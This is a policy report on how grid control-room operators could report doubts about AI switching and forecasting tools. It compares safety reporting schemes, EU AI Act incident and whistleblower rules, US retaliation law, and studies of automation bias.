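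CROSS has received reports of faulty design software for years. According to ICE's *Safety lessons from CROSS-UK reports*, a building control officer checking whether designs met the rules in 2016 noticed the same calculation error more than once. The cause turned out to be a flaw in the design program. The engineers who submitted the designs had missed the error, perhaps because each saw only their own results. In a 2017 case, several columns for an eight-storey building were missing from drawings generated from a 3D model, and the error got as far as construction.

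In April, CROSS (2026) published a report from someone who had found a steel section with incorrect properties in an analysis program's database. Any engineer who selected that section could have made a correct calculation from a wrong number, so CROSS recommends several kinds of check. A grid tool with the wrong limit for a line would fail in the same way. A few months earlier, CROSS had published a report on the risks of outdated design software.

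Lockhart's *Digital reflections* describes a review of more than 900 CROSS reports, of which 43 per cent involved a digital process and 22 per cent calculation errors. The figures show that people will report software problems to a scheme that wasn't set up specifically for software.

The software in these examples was conventional. Jones (2025), in *Roundtable*, summarises a discussion among professionals about AI's potential risks in structural engineering, not a set of fault reports. ASRS has supplied data for FAA work on how crews manage automation, a broader category than AI. The schemes offer good evidence on how to collect doubts about software, but much less on what people would report about AI.

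### What grid companies already share

North American grid companies do have a voluntary way to learn from one another's failures. NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) describes version 4.0, which took effect in January 2020. The process has six steps:

1. The company assesses the event, puts it in a category and tells its regional reliability body, such as ReliabilityFirst.
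2. The two may hold a planning call to decide how much analysis the event needs.
3. The company submits a brief report.
4. For a more serious event, it also submits a full analysis of the sequence, causes and corrective actions.
5. The company drafts any lessons for the industry, and NERC staff and technical groups review them before publication.
6. NERC and the regional body close the case.

The five categories are based on the effect on the grid. The highest includes an unintended loss of 10,000 megawatts of demand. The lowest includes a loss of monitoring or control that significantly affects a control centre's decisions for at least 30 minutes. Unacceptable results from the state estimator or contingency analysis are examples of such a loss. FirstEnergy's alarm failure in 2003 would probably qualify today.

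Companies have used the process heavily for software. NERC counted 521 events involving control-room software between October 2013 and April 2019, almost eight a month. From this many cases, NERC can look for patterns that a single company would never see. NERC's *Event Analysis* page announced a new lesson in June 2025. NERC (2025) still describes this reporting as voluntary. It is separate from the brief notices that companies must send after certain events, usually within 24 hours, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*.

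But the process would easily miss the line 12 case. The operator refused the plan and nothing failed, so there was no qualifying event. NERC encourages companies to share lessons from other occurrences, so the operator's employer could voluntarily write up this one. The operator has no role in the process, so if managers decide the tool was fine, the case goes no further.

The categories also fit a broken tool better than a misleading one. A state estimator that produces no acceptable result for half an hour has clearly failed, but the failure is less obvious when an AI tool produces one plausible but dangerous plan in a night of sound ones. NERC could add a category for recommendations that would have broken a grid limit if an operator had accepted them. This would cover near misses without inviting reports of every mild disagreement.

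NERC's process for publishing lessons leaves out vendor-specific details unless someone has discussed and coordinated them with the vendor. This may be fair to a supplier whose product turns out to be sound, but a company reading about "a switching tool" can't tell whether it owns the same one. For AI, the product's name and version may be the most useful part of the warning.

Member companies of the North American Transmission Forum share operating experience and review one another's practices in confidence. They may well be franker there than in a document that NERC can pass to government authorities on request. But the Forum serves companies, so an operator's doubt reaches it only if the employer decides to raise it.

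### Attempts to include individual grid staff

NASA lists public utilities among the fields that have used the ASRS model, but its briefing does not name a scheme. In a well-documented attempt in California, a union and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large utility, began a pilot in November 2010 for staff who maintain and build high-voltage lines and substations. IBEW Local 1245's *How to report a PG&E close call* (2010) told staff to telephone or email the chair of the union's safety committee. The company promised not to discipline anyone for a human error they reported, provided the error had not injured anyone, damaged equipment, affected customers or violated company values. PG&E (2011) then agreed with the union to start a similar programme in its electric maintenance department.

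A union that receives reports is independent of management, and its officials already know the work. But both members and managers may worry that it will use the reports in the next pay dispute. These programmes also covered one company's field staff rather than its control-room staff.

By 2013, some PG&E managers wanted to pool reports across companies. *Thank you from PG&E* (Malashenko and Doll, 2013), an email exchange between PG&E and the state regulator, discusses the idea of a safe central source of information for all gas utilities. Doll, who worked at PG&E, had visited the NASA team that runs ASRS. Malashenko, a senior safety official at the regulator, replied that she had been thinking along the same lines.

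In 2016, State Senator Jerry Hill proposed a law to create such a scheme for electricity and gas. The bill would have let employees, contractors and members of the public send confidential reports, possibly to a third party. It would have barred the regulator from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, and barred employers from punishing staff for taking part. A control-room operator could have reported a doubtful software recommendation without going through the company.

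The pilot was due to start by July 2017 and end in January 2022. It would have cost $500,000 to set up and $3.5 million a year to run. A policy committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1, but it lapsed in the Assembly in November 2016, according to the California Legislature's *Current Bill Status* (2016). Legislative analysts had recorded objections from the rail industry, which already had C3RS, and from cable companies, which found the wording vague. Narrowing the bill to electricity and gas presumably addressed both objections. No organisation had registered support when the policy committee examined the bill in June.

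### What a shared database adds

In a hypothetical example, 20 grid companies use the same AI tool, and each encounters a particular fault on average once every ten years. The fault would appear in a shared database about twice a year.

How soon would someone see a pattern? Let *m* be the number of reports to expect over a period. If the faults occur independently, the chance of receiving at least two reports is:

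1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m)

The table applies this to three years of use.

| | Reports to expect in three years | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| One company that records every case | 0.3 | 4% |
| 20 companies that share every case | 6 | 98% |
| 20 companies that share half | 3 | 80% |
| 20 companies that share a quarter | 1.5 | 44% |

Even if three-quarters of the cases go unreported, the shared database is about 12 times as likely to reveal the pattern as one company with perfect records.

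Unlike a supplier, an outside body can also compare different companies' products. For instance, if two suppliers use the same weather service, a fault in its data could make both forecasts wrong on the same evenings. Each supplier might look for the fault in its own model and find nothing.

The benefit depends on someone recognising that two reports describe the same fault, though one operator may write "wrong breaker position" and another "unsafe switching plan". ASRS analysts use a standard set of codes for this. A grid scheme would need codes for details such as the type of tool, its version and the suspect input, and would have to keep enough of these details to match reports after removing the names.

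### Proposals for AI incident reporting

The most thorough proposal, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), compares reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare in the United States. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established systems, so their study is better evidence of what designs exist than of how often such systems fail.

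Wei and Heim classify reporting systems by their goal, who submits and receives reports, what type of incident they cover, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity and what happens afterwards. The goal is important because few systems are good at both helping people learn from mistakes and holding companies responsible for harm. The prospect of a fine discourages the reports that people could learn from, so Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

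They regard ASRS as the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. They favor separating the receiving of reports from regulation partly because reporters may distrust a regulator, but also because a regulator may prefer not to ask for reports if a large number of them would make it look ineffective. Those reports would reflect less badly on an outside body.

They also recommend collecting reports from different groups of people. One study they cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Staff of the air traffic organisation supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added information to another 7 per cent. In a grid control room, the operator may know that the advice was wrong, the support engineer may know that the model had changed the day before, and the supplier may know that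 another customer had complained. A form only for operators would miss what the engineer and supplier know.

Existing public databases of AI incidents are a weak substitute for confidential reporting. Most of the leading contributors to the best-known one come from civil society, and Wei and Heim find that such databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. A journalist can report that a chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice, but people outside a control room are unlikely to hear about a switching plan that an operator refused.

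Other proposals differ mainly in who would run the system. Bills in the US Congress have proposed creating or exploring voluntary reporting at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. Another proposal would give government, industry and non-profit organisations a common format to use in their own systems. This would suit infrastructure, because a report from a waterworks could stay with people who understand pumps and still be comparable with one from a power grid. Several jurisdictions have instead required companies to report some AI incidents to the authorities, which serves accountability.

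Wei and Heim limit their study to general-purpose AI, such as large language models. A scheme with the same limit would cover CAISO's Genie if Genie relied on such a model, but could exclude TenneT's GridOptions or a forecasting model trained only on battery data. Operators can't be expected to know whether a tool uses general-purpose AI. A grid scheme would do better to accept doubts about any software that makes recommendations and let the analysts sort them afterwards.

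### Problems for a grid scheme

Small teams make confidentiality difficult for an outside scheme too. Suppose 20 companies employ 30 operators each, or 600 in all. If a published report names a tool that only four companies use, 120 people could have written it. If it also mentions a coastal grid and only one of the four has a coast, that leaves 30. The date of the night shift may reduce the number to three. Confidentiality is easier for ASRS because thousands of airline pilots report to it every month.

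To hide an operator's identity, the outside body could publish the month instead of the date, leave out which coast the report came from, or wait until a second company reports the same fault. These choices make the warning later or less precise, and they don't hide the operator from an employer who already has a record of who refused the recommendation and why. When the operator has also logged the doubt at work, protection from retaliation matters more than secrecy.

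Staff may also worry about how the outside body processes their reports. When NASA asked for public comments in 2025, one person recommended using language models to summarise reports. Another warned that any automated processing that could not guarantee anonymity would probably harm safety. A scheme that collects doubts about AI would have particular reason to tell staff whether it uses AI to process their reports.

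Details of the grid are also sensitive. NERC has special rules for information about critical energy infrastructure, and a saved snapshot may belong to the company, so an operator can't simply attach it to a report. The fault may be sensitive too. In the line 12 case, a false breaker signal led the tool to recommend overloading line 14. Other companies need to know this to protect themselves, but an attacker who read the same warning could learn to send a false signal.

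Wei and Heim distinguish between safety hazards, which people need to share so that others can learn, and security weaknesses, which can be dangerous to share. The breaker fault is both, so one solution would be to send the full warning only to the tool's supplier and the companies that use it, and publish a general version once they have fixed the fault. Researchers would then lose some of the value of a database like ASRS, whose reports anyone can search.

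The reports cannot be used to calculate failure rates either. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020. This 39 per cent fall is poor evidence that flying had become safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the number of reports as a valid statistical sample.

A grid company that compares two AI tools by their report counts could buy the worse one. Suppose the first makes 100 errors a year and operators report 40 per cent of them, while the second makes 400 and operators report 5 per cent. The first will have 40 reports and the second 20. Staff at the companies using the second tool may have given up reporting. A voluntary scheme doesn't collect the outcome records that would show whether a tool has few reports because it makes few errors or because staff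 don't report them.

A report also does not prove that anything was wrong. NASA does not verify the reports it publishes, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. In the hypothetical control room described earlier, four out of five doubts about the AI were mistaken, and a shared database would collect those too. It could label each entry as unexamined, reproduced or refuted, so that readers would not mistake ten reports of the same misunderstanding for ten confirmed faults. Companies that forward cases from their own investigations could supply most of those labels.

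Finally, a body with no power to punish can't force anyone to repair a tool. NASA's *Program Outputs* states that ASRS works through the cooperation of others. In aviation, the FAA can often act on a warning itself, such as by correcting its own charts. A warning about an AI tool might instead go to a supplier that disputes the fault and to 20 companies that each expect another to push for a repair.

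A grid scheme could ask every recipient to reply by a fixed date, then publish how many replied, without naming the reporter or describing the weakness. It could also pass the de-identified pattern to NERC, which can issue an industry-wide alert or propose a change to its standards. If the supplier still refuses to act, the operator's remaining option is to go to a regulator that can order a repair.

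## Reporting to regulators and protection from retaliation

The law distinguishes between a company's duty to report an incident to a regulator, an employee's freedom to report doubts without the company's permission, and the employee's protection from retaliation. For example, an operator at a US grid company can report doubts about an AI tool to the federal energy regulator even if the company has no duty to report it, but the federal law on grid reliability would not stop the company from dismissing the operator for doing so.

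### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems. It splits the duties between the provider, the firm that supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A grid company that builds its own tool is both. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. For infrastructure, these are safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That entry does not include railways, and AI in railway equipment comes under separate EU railway law. Most of the Act does not apply to it directly.

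A lot therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives two ways to qualify. Either the component's intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The provider determines the intended purpose, and a tool meant solely for user assistance, optimisation or automation has no safety function. A supplier that markets a switching tool as a way to cut congestion costs could argue that it is only an optimiser. A critic could reply that it still qualifies the second way, because bad switching advice can cut power to a hospital.

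The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before that amendment became law. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft counts a tool as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. It also requires the deployer to be a "critical entity", a company that its government has designated as essential under a separate EU directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small waterworks.

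The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples, several of which resemble tools already in control rooms:

| Tool in the draft | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports decisions about critical functions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for a person to check | No | Only enriches the person's decision |
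| Warns the control room of a coming outage so that staff can switch loads | No | One precaution among several, and does not act by itself |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm, although errors can affect stability |

A company would probably struggle to tell the first two apart. A switching tool like GridOptions is not on the list, and either example could serve as a precedent for it.

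The Commission reasons that a false outage warning doesn't cause an outage. This is fair for a warning, but bad switching advice can cause an outage if the operator follows it. Excluding tools because a person checks their output is also somewhat circular, since the high-risk rules include those meant to make such checks effective. The Commission does have a reason to draw the line narrowly, because if every forecast were high-risk, companies would spend money on compliance for tools whose failure other safety systems would catch.

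### What the high-risk rules will require

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it safely, for instance with a button. These product requirements ensure that an operator can refuse a recommendation, but they do not directly forbid an employer from punishing the operator for doing so.

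Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who needs a manager's permission to reject each recommendation would arguably lack that authority. The deployer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to investigate a fault that appears only in winter.

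Under Article 26, a deployer has duties even before anything has gone wrong. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a tool that only wastes money would not trigger it. If staff repeatedly refuse recommendations with good reason and save a snapshot each time, that pattern could well give the company reason to think there is a risk.

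None of these duties binds a grid company in December 2026. The rules on classification, oversight and deployers start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Lawmakers moved the date from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, records that only one of those standards for high-risk AI, the one on providers' quality management, had come out.

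Many tools will stay outside the rules even after that date. A high-risk system already on the market or in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, not to each individual copy. If a supplier sells one copy of a switching tool in November 2027, a grid company could buy the same unchanged tool in 2029 without the new duties applying. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. AI suppliers update their products often, so disputes about what counts as a significant change seem likely.

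Some parts of the Act already apply. Companies must support their staff's AI literacy, though they don't have to guarantee a particular level. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national authority. The Commission's AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). However, most of the rules relevant to an operator with doubts about a switching tool take effect more than a year after the complaints procedure opened.

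### Serious incidents and the two-day deadline

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The definition, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
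- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption. If the grid company notices the incident first, Article 26 requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

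The two-day deadline may apply to few blackouts, because a disruption has to be irreversible as well as serious. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the draft guidance calls a disruption serious if it causes an imminent threat. A three-hour power cut in a city could meet that test, but it would be hard to call irreversible once power is restored. The provider would still have to report any resulting death or serious injury.

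Even the irreversible cases may be reported under other laws instead. Article 73 limits AI incident reports to fundamental-rights breaches where a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft treats the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, as an equivalent for critical infrastructure. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The company running the service sends these, but the AI supplier needs to repair the model. A cybersecurity authority may also have less reason to ask why a tool gave bad advice when there was no attacker.

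Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify infrastructure tools as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. On the most natural reading, no grid tool can trigger the Article 73 duty before then. The European Commission's guidance was also late. A consultation on the draft opened on 26 September 2025, according to the Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found still no final version in late July 2026.

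A near miss is outside the definition. If operators refuse a dangerous plan 20 times, the malfunction has led to none of the four harms, because the operators prevented them. NIS2 lets companies report near misses voluntarily, but it deals with threats to data, networks and services.

### The Whistleblower Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this protection. Before then, people who reported concerns about AI were protected only if their report also concerned a subject that the Directive already covered, such as product safety or information security. The Directive works through national laws, so the details differ between countries.

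Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. An operator may use it first or go straight to an authority. The deadlines are as follows:

| | Company's internal channel | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Within 7 days | Within 7 days, unless the reporter objects or it would endanger their confidentiality |
| Give feedback on the action taken or planned | Within 3 months of the acknowledgement | Within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |

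These time limits suit a recurring fault, but the feedback doesn't have to include a solution. A company could meet the three-month deadline by replying that it is still investigating.

The Directive bans retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, a change of duties and a bad performance review. If an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, the employer has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. This would help an operator who loses their place on the shift rota a month after a report, because they would not have to prove the manager's motive.

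Protection also extends to people who turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Most doubts about a fairly reliable tool will be mistaken, so a law that protected only correct reports would leave most reporters unprotected. But the report has to be about a breach, meaning something that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules. A danger that does neither is not enough, and electricity supply isn't itself one of the areas the Directive lists.

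Staff may find it hard to identify the right authority. The European Commission's AI Office runs the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets the sender answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. But the tool is for people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. National authorities supervise high-risk infrastructure AI, even when one firm makes both the system and its underlying model, so a grid operator would usually need to report to one of them. In late July, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their contact points. It named Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, and said three more were awaiting final domestic decisions.

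### Mandatory reports and hotlines in the United States

US grid companies must report certain events under NERC's standard EOP-004, generally within 24 hours. The triggers are mostly physical and include an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes at a large company, the unexpected separation of part of the grid, and a complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes. FirstEnergy's alarm failure in 2003 might not have met the last trigger, because most of its system kept collecting data.

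The Department of Energy collects its own reports on a form called DOE-417. The most urgent events, such as cutting off 100 megawatts or more in an emergency, must be reported within an hour, and others within six hours or by the end of the next day. DOE-417, EOP-004 and NERC's voluntary process all lack a trigger for bad advice that an operator refused, so the authorities hear less about a tool when operators catch more of its mistakes.

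A third duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, which requires companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Companies have no duty under the law until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. Even once the rule is in force, the law defines a cyber incident as one that occurs "without lawful authority". A company might therefore have to report a false breaker signal that an attacker sent to a switching tool, but it would not have to report one caused by a worn contact, even if the tool gave the same dangerous advice.

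Operators can report to a regulator without waiting for the company to act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves and enforces NERC's standards, runs an Enforcement Hotline for matters within its jurisdiction. Callers can remain anonymous, and FERC staff treat what they learn as non-public. Staff can try to settle a problem or give an informal opinion, which doesn't bind FERC. NERC separately takes complaints about possible violations of its standards, and people who complain can ask it not to disclose their identity.

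Both routes work best if the operator can cite a rule. For example, NERC's standard TOP-010 requires grid companies to have a process for dealing with poor data and poor analysis in their real-time assessments of the grid. It also requires a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor has failed. FirstEnergy's operators had no such monitor in 2003. Today, an operator who found that the monitor didn't work could report a specific violation. No similar rule covers a tool that recommends bad switching plans the evening before they are carried out, unless the company also uses the tool's output in its real-time assessments.

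### Retaliation laws by sector

Congress has protected workers one industry at a time. The table compares the main federal laws for nuclear, pipeline and rail staff with the legal position of grid staff.

| Sector | Law | Reports it protects | Refusals it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Energy Reorganization Act, section 211 | Suspected violations of nuclear safety law | Refusing an unlawful practice, after telling the employer why it is unlawful |
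| Pipelines | Title 49, section 60129 | Suspected violations of pipeline safety law | Refusing an unlawful practice, after telling the employer why it is unlawful |
| Rail | Title 49, section 20109 | Suspected violations of rail safety or security law, and hazardous conditions | Refusing to break the law; refusing work that poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, under strict conditions |
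| Grid reliability | None | None | None |

Nuclear, pipeline and rail workers have 180 days to complain of retaliation to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to give them their jobs back with lost pay. They have to show that their report contributed to the employer's decision, even if it wasn't the only reason. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report.

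The rail law is the most useful for doubts about software because it covers good-faith reports of a hazardous safety condition, even if no rule was broken. A train dispatcher who reports that an AI tool keeps proposing conflicting routes would therefore have a strong case for protection. A pipeline controller with a similar worry about pressure settings would have to connect it to a suspected violation. Nuclear workers have somewhat broader protection than pipeline controllers, since section 211 also covers taking part in other action to carry out the purposes of the nuclear safety laws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can separately penalise a plant that retaliates.

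Grid workers have no equivalent protection. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the basis for the mandatory reliability standards, covers who writes the standards, how FERC approves them and how companies are penalized for violations, but not retaliation against employees. Congress added that section in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The same act extended the nuclear whistleblower law to more workers and let them go to federal court if the Labor Department took more than a year to decide their complaints, so lawmakers were thinking about whistleblowers in the energy industry when they made grid standards mandatory.

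Some grid workers can rely on other laws. Federal whistleblower law protects Bonneville Power Administration staff, who are federal employees, if they disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If bad switching advice could put power on a line where a crew is working, any private-sector operator could report it as a workplace hazard under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. That law gives operators only 30 days to complain of retaliation, and only the Labor Department can take the employer to court. Waterworks staff also have 30 days to complain under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

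State laws vary widely. New York protects private employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They must normally try to tell the employer before going to a public body. California's general whistleblower law requires employees to have reasonable cause to believe that the law has been broken. In Texas, the main court-made exception to an employer's freedom to dismiss private staff covers only people who refuse to commit a crime.

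### AI whistleblower laws

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, could close much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that the development, deployment or use of AI may pose to public safety. Because the bill covers use as well as development, and defines employers broadly, it could apply to a grid company that has only bought an AI tool. It was still in committee at the start of 2026, and it lapses in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

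State AI laws mostly protect people at AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers firms that train the most powerful models. It protects their employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at such a firm who warns about a catastrophic risk may qualify, but a grid operator using the firm's model would not. New York's RAISE Act also targets developers of very large models.

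Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires companies that use AI to control a critical facility, in whole or in part, to write a risk management policy. The requirement might not cover a tool that only makes recommendations. The law also doesn't protect employees who report that their company ignores its own policy.

### A dangerous tool and no broken rule

Suppose on nine evenings in two months, a switching tool recommends a plan that would overload a transformer if one line failed. Operators reject it each time and use another plan. The company's internal review closes the case because the tool "meets its specification". Nothing has failed and no customer has lost power. The operator who reported the pattern can't name a rule that the company has clearly broken, but wants to take the nine records to a regulator.

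| | EU, December 2026 | EU from December 2027, if the tool is high-risk and not exempt | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company report the pattern? | Not under the AI Act | Yes, if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk; it must also suspend use | Not under EOP-004, DOE-417 or CIRCIA |
| Where can the operator go? | The national AI authority, if there is one, or the energy regulator | The national AI authority | FERC's hotline or NERC |
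| Could the authority order a repair? | Difficult under the AI Act, since the high-risk rules don't apply yet | Yes | Difficult unless the company has broken a reliability standard |
| Does the law protect the operator? | Only if they reasonably believe there is a breach, unless national law is wider | Probably, if they report the company's failure to act | Not under federal grid law; it depends on the state |

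The operators kept the grid within its limits on all nine evenings by refusing the plan, as TOP-001 allows, so the company may have no violation to report. The danger remains that another operator will accept the plan.

In the EU, the operator could argue that they reasonably believed the company was breaking the AI Act. That belief might be reasonable even if it was wrong, because the Commission's examples of high-risk and ordinary tools are very similar and for two years the Act gave August 2026 as the starting date. But an operator who fears for their job would be relying on a court to forgive a mistake about the law. If the company never took any steps to train staff on the tool, the operator could also report that. The literacy duty already applies, so the report would concern an actual breach. However, an authority could resolve it by getting the company to run a course, while the tool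 went on recommending the same plan.

National law may offer more protection than the Directive. The Dutch whistleblower law covers improper conduct that endangers people's safety or the proper functioning of a company, provided the public interest is at stake. A recurring pattern counts in favour of a public interest. An operator in the Netherlands could argue that closing the case after nine dangerous recommendations was improper, without first having to establish whether the tool is high-risk. The same operator might have no protection in a country that has copied only the Directive's minimum list.

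The US operator can call FERC, whose staff may take an interest. If the same faulty data feeds the company's real-time assessments, they can investigate a possible violation of TOP-010. Otherwise they can ask questions informally, but the operator has little reason to expect an order. If the company finds out who called and dismisses the operator, the operator could claim in a New York court that the tool was a substantial and specific danger to the public. The employer would probably reply that nine correct refusals show there was no such danger. In Texas, the operator would probably have no claim unless a contract or union agreement limits dismissals.

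Handing over the saved snapshots creates a separate legal risk for the operator. The EU Directive shields people from liability for disclosing information if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. US trade-secret law gives immunity for confidential disclosures to officials, but only if they are made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An operator who can't identify a violation would be safer describing the nine cases to FERC without handing over the files, and letting FERC ask the company for them.

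## What makes staff report or stay silent

Legal protection matters only once an operator wants to report. Before that, the operator has to notice that a recommendation may be wrong, expect fair treatment for saying so, and think a report is worth the effort. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from aviation, medicine and laboratories. Researchers have also studied people using AI advice in real and simulated control rooms, but the two main studies described below didn't test bad advice.

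### Noticing a bad recommendation

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission in 2003 when they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. An operator who moved power onto line 12 after the crew told them about the open breaker would have made an error of commission. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a research review for nuclear safety specialists, Stein (2026) concludes that experts are less prone to both errors than novices, but not immune.

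People also check a tool's recommendations less as it proves reliable. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations and a proper check takes five minutes. Operators who check everything will spend more than eight hours for each error they find, and the other 99 checks will seem like wasted effort. Psychologists call the resulting habit learned carelessness. Because of it, a tool's worst failure may well come after operators have stopped looking for errors.

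People do not always know how they will behave. In research that Stein describes, pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so when the alert came in a simulator. The automation was conventional, but the result suggests caution about surveys that ask people to predict their own performance. In a 2024 survey by NERC, 53 per cent agreed that they would know when the system gave a bad answer and 47 per cent disagreed. With only 47 responses, that is a difference of about three people, and not all respondents were operators. Nobody tested whether those who agreed could recognise a bad answer.

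In the experiment closest to a control room, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 chemical engineering graduate students run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. About half had an AI tool that recommended actions and control settings. This group reacted and recovered the plant faster and kept closer to the expert response, but the final consequences for the plant were about the same in both groups.

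The students with AI also scored lower on situational awareness, the understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. (The paper's abstract describes an increase, but its results section reports lower scores.) Eye tracking showed that during a critical alarm they looked at the AI's suggestion more than at the written procedure. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, a paper on a similar tool, reports the same trade-off and warns that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the advice.

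In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the AI's advice was as good as the researchers could make it, so the students were right to follow it. The experiment therefore didn't measure how many would have caught a bad suggestion. The lower awareness is still worrying, because a person needs a picture of the plant that doesn't come from the tool to see that the tool is wrong. Svensson expects a similar difficulty on the grid, where operators of automated systems will have less information for building that picture than they had under manual control.

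The evidence on TenneT's GridOptions has the same gap. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight senior operators who used it. The operators scored 90 out of 100 for completing tasks, and their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. The study shows that operators can use the tool comfortably, but it did not include a case in which the tool gave poor advice, so it does not show whether they know when to reject it. Viebahn and colleagues recommend adding such a case. They also note that operators who trust the tool less might behave differently, and that a stressful shift might change the results.

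Medical researchers have tested the effects of wrong AI advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which patients would need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent on the researchers' measure, even though the screen also showed data that didn't support the prediction. Stein summarises another experiment, in which accurate AI raised the diagnostic accuracy of clinicians in 13 US states by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI came with an explanation, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an explanation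 beside a switching plan will help operators notice when the plan is wrong.

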